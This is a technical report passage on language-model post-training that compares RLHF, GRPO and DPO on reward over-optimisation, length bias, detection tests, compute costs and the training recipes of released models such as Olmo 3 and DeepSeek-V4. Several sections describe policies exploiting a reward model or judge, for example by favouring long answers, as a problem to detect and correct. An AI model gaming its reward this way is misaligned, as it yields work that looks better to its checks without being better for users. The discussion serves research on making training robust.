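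In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest model when each had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both improved considerably and came close to the results of pooling all the labels. An ensemble takes more memory and computation during training than a single model. Averaging the models' weights into one network avoids this and performed about as well as the ensemble for the smaller models.

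Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members share. If the preference data favour long answers, every reward model trained on them may favour long answers too. *PIRA* (2025) says that ensembles give partial protection, and that many of the more elaborate methods for making reward models robust are difficult to apply in practice.

### Early stopping and length control

Early stopping is the simplest remedy and works with any of the three methods. Developers save the policy at intervals and keep the version that does best on a trusted measure. This avoids the later decline but doesn't improve the best performance reached in training. With DPO, developers should save the first version well before the end of the first pass through the data, because Rafailov and colleagues found early peaks in performance.

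It can also hide a problem that developers could fix. Park and colleagues changed the DPO loss to account for length separately, by multiplying the difference in length by a small constant and adding the result to the gap between the implicit rewards. With a constant of 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a predicted 73% chance of winning instead of 50%, so the policy learns less from that pair and more from pairs in which the shorter response won.

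In Park and colleagues' test on Anthropic's data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first 10% of a pass through the training set, and its win rate peaked there. With length control, the win rate improved steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, so its bias is unlikely to explain the shorter answers' advantage. Park and colleagues also report that, at equal answer length, length control raised win rates by up to about 20% on this data and 15% on summaries.

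*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another version of DPO that reduces the influence of length. This version produced responses 10% to 40% shorter than ordinary DPO's, with better results.

Length control does not stop over-optimisation in general. Rafailov and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' method to summarisation and still saw the win rate rise and then fall. The method may even have worsened the decline, and at low KL divergence the policy did worse than one trained with ordinary DPO. A policy that can no longer gain from length can exploit other features, and developers would have to identify each one to correct for it.

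### Pessimistic objectives

Pessimistic methods such as χPO don't require developers to know which feature the policy will exploit. Huang and colleagues, who proposed χPO, argue that existing methods over-optimise partly because they use their data badly, not only because the data are incomplete. Under χPO's assumptions, the trained policy is never much worse than the reference policy, even when the data cover few good responses.

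Adding a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss can prevent likelihood displacement, but Huang and colleagues prove that it doesn't generally give the same protection against over-optimisation as χPO. The proofs that it gives this protection rely on a mathematical condition that language models don't meet.

The case for χPO is still mainly theoretical. Huang and colleagues compared it with DPO on the Reddit summaries, but one task is weak evidence about general chat models. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the theory to noisy labels and to labels altered to protect privacy. Pessimism can also make the policy miss excellent responses that are rare in the data.

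Retraining has the best experimental support of these remedies, but the policy in Wolf and colleagues' experiments was hundreds of times smaller than many models in use in 2026. The gain from larger reward models is encouraging because developers can use much larger ones than the researchers did.

### Detecting over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is easiest to detect in RLHF, because developers can check the reward model's explicit predictions against people's preferences. Suppose the latest policy's responses score 1 point higher than an earlier version's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should prefer the newer responses 73% of the time. If people prefer them only 55% of the time, and that share keeps falling as the scores rise, the policy is exploiting the reward model.

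This test requires new human judgements of the current policy's responses, because the reward model may still rank old preference pairs correctly while scoring the new responses wrongly. Without them, RLHF can be the more misleading method, since its reward keeps rising whether or not quality improves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, safety tests and adversarial prompts, which are written to make the model fail.

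DPO's implicit reward is much less useful for this purpose. Its average over the policy's own responses is exactly β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so it rises whenever the policy moves further away, whether or not the responses improve. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy nor the training loss predicted the quality of the policy's summaries. Developers using DPO can track response length and KL divergence on fresh samples, but they still need people or a trusted judge to compare successive versions.

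In iterative methods, how easily developers can detect over-optimisation depends on the labeller. With a fixed reward model, they can run the same test as in RLHF between rounds, before the next batch of labels affects the policy. Detection is hardest when the policy judges its own responses, because the judge changes with the policy and a rising score may only mean that the judge's standards have changed. Developers could detect such a change by scoring the same responses with the current judge and an earlier version, but only human judgements could show which version was right.

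## Costs and the methods used in released models

Developers often choose a method by how much compute it needs. Offline DPO needs by far the least for training, because the policy generates no responses during training. In one released model, reinforcement learning took 145 times as many processor-hours as DPO. Many developers still use both, usually running DPO first.

### Memory and stored probabilities

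The table compares the main costs when a reward model labels the new responses:

| | PPO | GRPO | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in training | Policy and critic | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| Frozen networks | Reference policy and reward model | Reference policy and reward model | Reference policy | Reference policy, plus a reward model between rounds |
| New responses | At least one per prompt, for every batch | Several per prompt, for every batch | None | Several per prompt, once a round |
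| Labels | Preference pairs for the reward model | Preference pairs for the reward model | Preference pairs | Preference pairs for the reward model |
| Main settings to tune | β, clipping, sampling, two learning rates | β, clipping, sampling, group size, learning rate | β, learning rate, length of training | As for DPO, plus the pairing rule and number of rounds |
| Generating in parallel | Harder, because the weights keep changing | Harder, because the weights keep changing | Finished before training | Easy, because the weights stay fixed during a round |

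A network in training takes far more memory than a frozen one, because the optimiser keeps several extra numbers for every weight. In a common set-up, training takes 16 bytes per weight and a frozen copy takes 2. A 7-billion-parameter network then needs 112 gigabytes to train but only 14 to keep frozen. If every network is this size, the totals are:

- PPO: 252 gigabytes
- GRPO: 140 gigabytes
- DPO: 126 gigabytes
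- DPO without the reference policy in memory: 112 gigabytes

These totals leave out the memory for processing the text. Dropping the critic saves 112 gigabytes, nearly half of PPO's total, and the computation for training it.

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so developers can run the reference policy over the data once, store two probabilities for each pair, and then unload it from memory. *mSFT* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on 366,700 pairs, so the stored numbers would fill about 3 megabytes. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, puts the saving at about half of peak memory, but in the calculation above it is only 11% because the optimiser takes up most of the memory. The saving approaches half only if the trained and frozen copies take similar amounts of memory, for example when training adjusts just a small set of added weights.

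Storing the reference policy's probabilities saves little computation if training goes through the data once, since the reference policy has to process every response anyway. With several passes, storing them avoids repeating that work. Iterative DPO can compute and store new probabilities each round. PPO and GRPO can't compute them before training because the responses are generated during training.

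### Processor time

DPO takes longer than supervised fine-tuning because each example contains two responses, and the reference policy also has to process both. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes through the data on a single H100 GPU took an estimated 11 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 33 for DPO.

Reinforcement learning can take far longer. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. All four had a DPO stage followed by reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO:

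| Model | DPO, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning: training | Reinforcement learning: generation | Reinforcement learning total as a multiple of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 |

The cost of reinforcement learning depends mainly on how many tokens the policy generates. The Think models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Training processed 18.7 billion tokens for the 32B Think model and 0.56 billion for the 32B Instruct model.

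The DPO column leaves out the compute used to generate the preference data, so it understates DPO's total. Other models generated the roughly 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3 Think. If the preferred responses were also about 10,000 tokens long, they came to 2 billion tokens. At the 32B Think run's rate, generating them would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, eleven times as many as the DPO run. With those hours included, reinforcement learning would use about 12 times as much compute as DPO, instead of 145 times. This rough estimate suggests that much of DPO's compute advantage depends on someone else having already produced the data, or on reusing it many times.

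Generation is slow because the processor has to read the whole model from memory for every token. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found in a benchmark for *Olmo 3* that generation used only about 1% of the processors' arithmetic capacity, even after they had improved the software. In a typical run, writing the responses for one update took about 1,000 seconds and training on them took 125. They therefore gave the 32B Think model 20 machines for generation and 8 for training. Lanchantin and colleagues instead used 8 GPUs for generation and 32 for training, probably because their policy wrote much shorter answers.

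Better software made Olmo 3's training much faster. Responses averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000, so waiting for the longest response in each batch could have wasted up to 54% of the computation. Ettinger and colleagues instead started a new response whenever one finished. They also loaded new weights into the generating machines without stopping them. Several versions of the policy could therefore generate parts of the same response, so the fastest setup is not strictly on-policy. Together with other improvements, these changes raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. A 7B Think run that had taken about 15 days took 6 with the new software and performed similarly.

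Post-training has become a larger share of total training. *mSFT* estimates that it made up about 0.3% to 0.5% of the computation for OLMo 2. For Olmo 3's 32B Think model, DPO and reinforcement learning took about 8% of the GPU-hours. GPU-hours, unlike computation, include idle time, but that difference can't explain most of the increase.

### Experiments and labels

Most of the computation goes on experiments rather than on the final runs. Across all the Olmo 3 models, Morrison and colleagues counted the following:

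| | Final runs, GPU-hours | Experiments and failed runs, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 |

DPO took 34 hours of experiments for every hour of final training, and reinforcement learning took 11. DPO's ratio is higher because its runs are short enough for developers to try many datasets and settings, not because it is harder to tune. With experiments included, reinforcement learning took 21 times as many hours as DPO, compared with 59 times for the final runs alone.

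Expensive runs also limit how much developers can test. Ettinger and colleagues could not test every combination of data and settings for reinforcement learning. They tried changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics, and reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model. For DPO, they could test a full range of learning rates in about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run. DPO still needed this tuning, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes testing five learning rates between 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 32B OLMo 2.

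The DPO stage can now be done without human labels, which were once a major cost. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred response in each pair came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Nobody compared the two responses, because the developers assumed that the larger model's would usually be better.

### Recipes from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V4

Meta switched from PPO to DPO between Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). For Llama 2, it used rejection sampling in the early rounds and added PPO towards the end. In each round of Llama 3's training, a reward model picked the best of several responses for fine-tuning, and DPO then trained the policy on recent preference pairs. Meta reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO for such large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

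The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 (2024) in three stages, using supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A strong model provided the preference labels, and some of the responses it labeled came from the model being trained. Lambert says including these responses helps DPO adjust the tokens the model is likely to write. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 kept the same three stages.

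Lambert lists several other 2025 models trained with DPO. SmolLM 3 used it on reasoning traces after fine-tuning. Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-adjusted version on semi-online data, before a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a related loss in one offline stage, on data scored by a reward model that writes out its judgements.

Other developers reversed the order or left DPO out. For Llama 4 (2025), Meta ran online reinforcement learning before a light round of DPO, because it had found that too much fine-tuning and DPO beforehand could restrict what the model explored during reinforcement learning. Alibaba's report on Qwen 3 (2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for its largest models, first on problems with checkable answers and then on general tasks, but no DPO stage.

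To build DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek says it first trained separate specialists for different subjects, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then merged their abilities into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes responses and learns to match a specialist's token probabilities on them. This gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO usually uses one score for a whole response (*A Brief Overview*, 2026). According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a post on a personal technical blog, V4 also learned to judge responses itself, so it needed little human labelling. DeepSeek's summary of its recipe doesn't mention DPO.

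Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest public models, do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether they use DPO. Lambert suggests that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it is based more on his knowledge of the field than on published comparisons.

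### Why DPO often comes first

Ettinger and colleagues tested the order directly on the 7B Think model. Each row comes from a single run:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | Instruction following (IFEval) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 77.9 | 67.8 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 75.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 70.7 |
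| Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 | 73.4 |

DPO helped most with programming and reinforcement learning helped most with instruction following, so combining them kept most of both gains. On tasks that reinforcement learning targeted directly, the policy usually reached about the same score with or without DPO beforehand. The advantage from DPO lasted mainly on tasks that reinforcement learning did not improve.

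Running DPO first can also increase the number of problems that are useful for reinforcement learning, since GRPO gets no training signal from a problem that the policy never solves. After DPO, the 7B model was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes more frequent.

The responses that produced this improvement did not come from Olmo. Further fine-tuning on the preferred Qwen responses lowered an early 7B model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, because the model had already learned from better examples. DPO on the same responses, paired with much worse ones, raised the average to 72.9. The method, called delta learning, assumes that the difference between two responses can improve a policy even if neither is worth imitating. The result is a good counterexample to the view that DPO needs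 responses from the current policy, although the experiment does not compare these pairs with pairs sampled from that policy. Lambert thinks DPO is especially useful in recipes like Olmo's, which draw on data from many other models.

Reinforcement learning can also undo some of DPO's gains. The 32B Instruct model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 42.2% after fine-tuning to 69.7% after DPO, then fell to 59.8% after reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, rose at both stages, from 8.2% to 23.3% and then to 57.9%. A developer who mainly wanted a pleasant chat model might have stopped after DPO.

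Extending reinforcement learning was clearly worthwhile for the 32B Think reasoning model. The initial run raised its score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows unfamiliar instructions, from 34.4 to 47.6. Another 21 days of training raised the score to 68.1, and performance was still improving when the developers ran out of computing time.

### Automatically checkable rewards

Most of this reinforcement learning uses no learned reward model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training with checkable rewards keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Olmo 3's checkers checked mathematical answers, ran code against test cases, and tested whether a response met every constraint stated in the prompt.

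Using a checker instead of a learned reward model removes one of the main objections to RLHF, that the reward model only estimates what the preference pairs already contain. A checker gives new and usually correct information about every response the policy writes, and it leaves fewer mistakes to exploit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was trained through GRPO with rules that scored accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that it avoided a neural reward model because large-scale training might exploit it. DeepSeek also abandoned reward models that score each step of an answer, partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether one is correct.

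Automatic checks leave the policy less to exploit, so developers may not need the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it and saw neither over-optimisation nor instability. Without the penalty, GRPO doesn't need a reference policy, so it can hold just the network being trained and the copies that generate responses. In the 7-billion-parameter example, training that network takes 112 gigabytes, the same as DPO with stored probabilities. Generating responses then accounts for nearly all the extra computing resources GRPO needs compared with DPO.

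Checkers also take work to build and run. Many of Olmo 3's programming problems needed new test cases, which a language model wrote. The developers kept a problem only if a sample solution passed more than 80% of its tests. They ran the tests on a separate cloud service because a single program could use hundreds of megabytes of memory.

Chat has no equivalent check, so another language model scored the responses to Olmo 3 Think's general chat prompts from 0 to 1. These prompts made up about a fifth of the 104,869 used in its reinforcement learning, and they seem to have prevented a narrower kind of over-optimisation. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise instructions, the policy followed instructions better but its AlpacaEval scores fell. When they trained on the full mixture, the policy improved about as much at following instructions and kept its chat quality.

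When rewards can be checked, training on freshly sampled responses matters more than the choice of loss, since DPO on such responses matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs.

### OffSeeker: offline training for research agents

Fresh responses are most expensive when the policy has to use outside services to produce them. A research agent, for example, answers a question by searching the web, reading pages and searching again. Every training attempt takes computing time and money, and the services can fail or limit requests.

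Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured these costs in *OffSeeker* by training an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. Fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that the searches for the full online training of two other agents cost at least $2,918 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive.

They then trained OffSeeker, an agent based on Qwen3-8B, entirely offline. It first learned to imitate 33,000 successful research sessions by stronger models. The fine-tuned agent then made several attempts at each of a set of questions, and a language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per question, and about 21,000 in all after filtering. DPO trained on these pairs without any further searching. The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer, which had online reinforcement learning and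 is the same size:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuning only | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese version | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker leads on three benchmarks and WebExplorer on the other three. This is a strong result for offline training, but OffSeeker had most of its ability after fine-tuning, and DPO added only 1 to 4 points. Online reinforcement learning has sometimes added much more. It raised a larger agent, WebSailor-v2, from 24.4 to 35.3 on BrowseComp and from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese version, but it changed DeepDive's scores on the same two benchmarks by less than a point. These gains show how much each method can add, but they don't establish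 which is better because the agents differ in size and training data.

Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but they count only searches during online reinforcement learning. The agent also searched the live web while it produced the attempts for DPO. The 21,000 DPO pairs, with at most four per question, required at least 5,250 questions and 21,000 attempts. Using another model on their questions, Zhou and colleagues measured an average of about 11 tool calls per attempt. At that rate, 21,000 attempts would take about 235,000 calls. If all were searches at the paper's price of $1 per 1,000, they would cost $235, not much less than the 50 GRPO updates.

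The larger saving comes from reusing the data. Each online reinforcement learning run needs new searches, which cost money, even if the run only tests a learning rate. DPO can train on the same 21,000 pairs any number of times, and because Zhou and colleagues released the pairs, other teams can also train on them without paying for searches.
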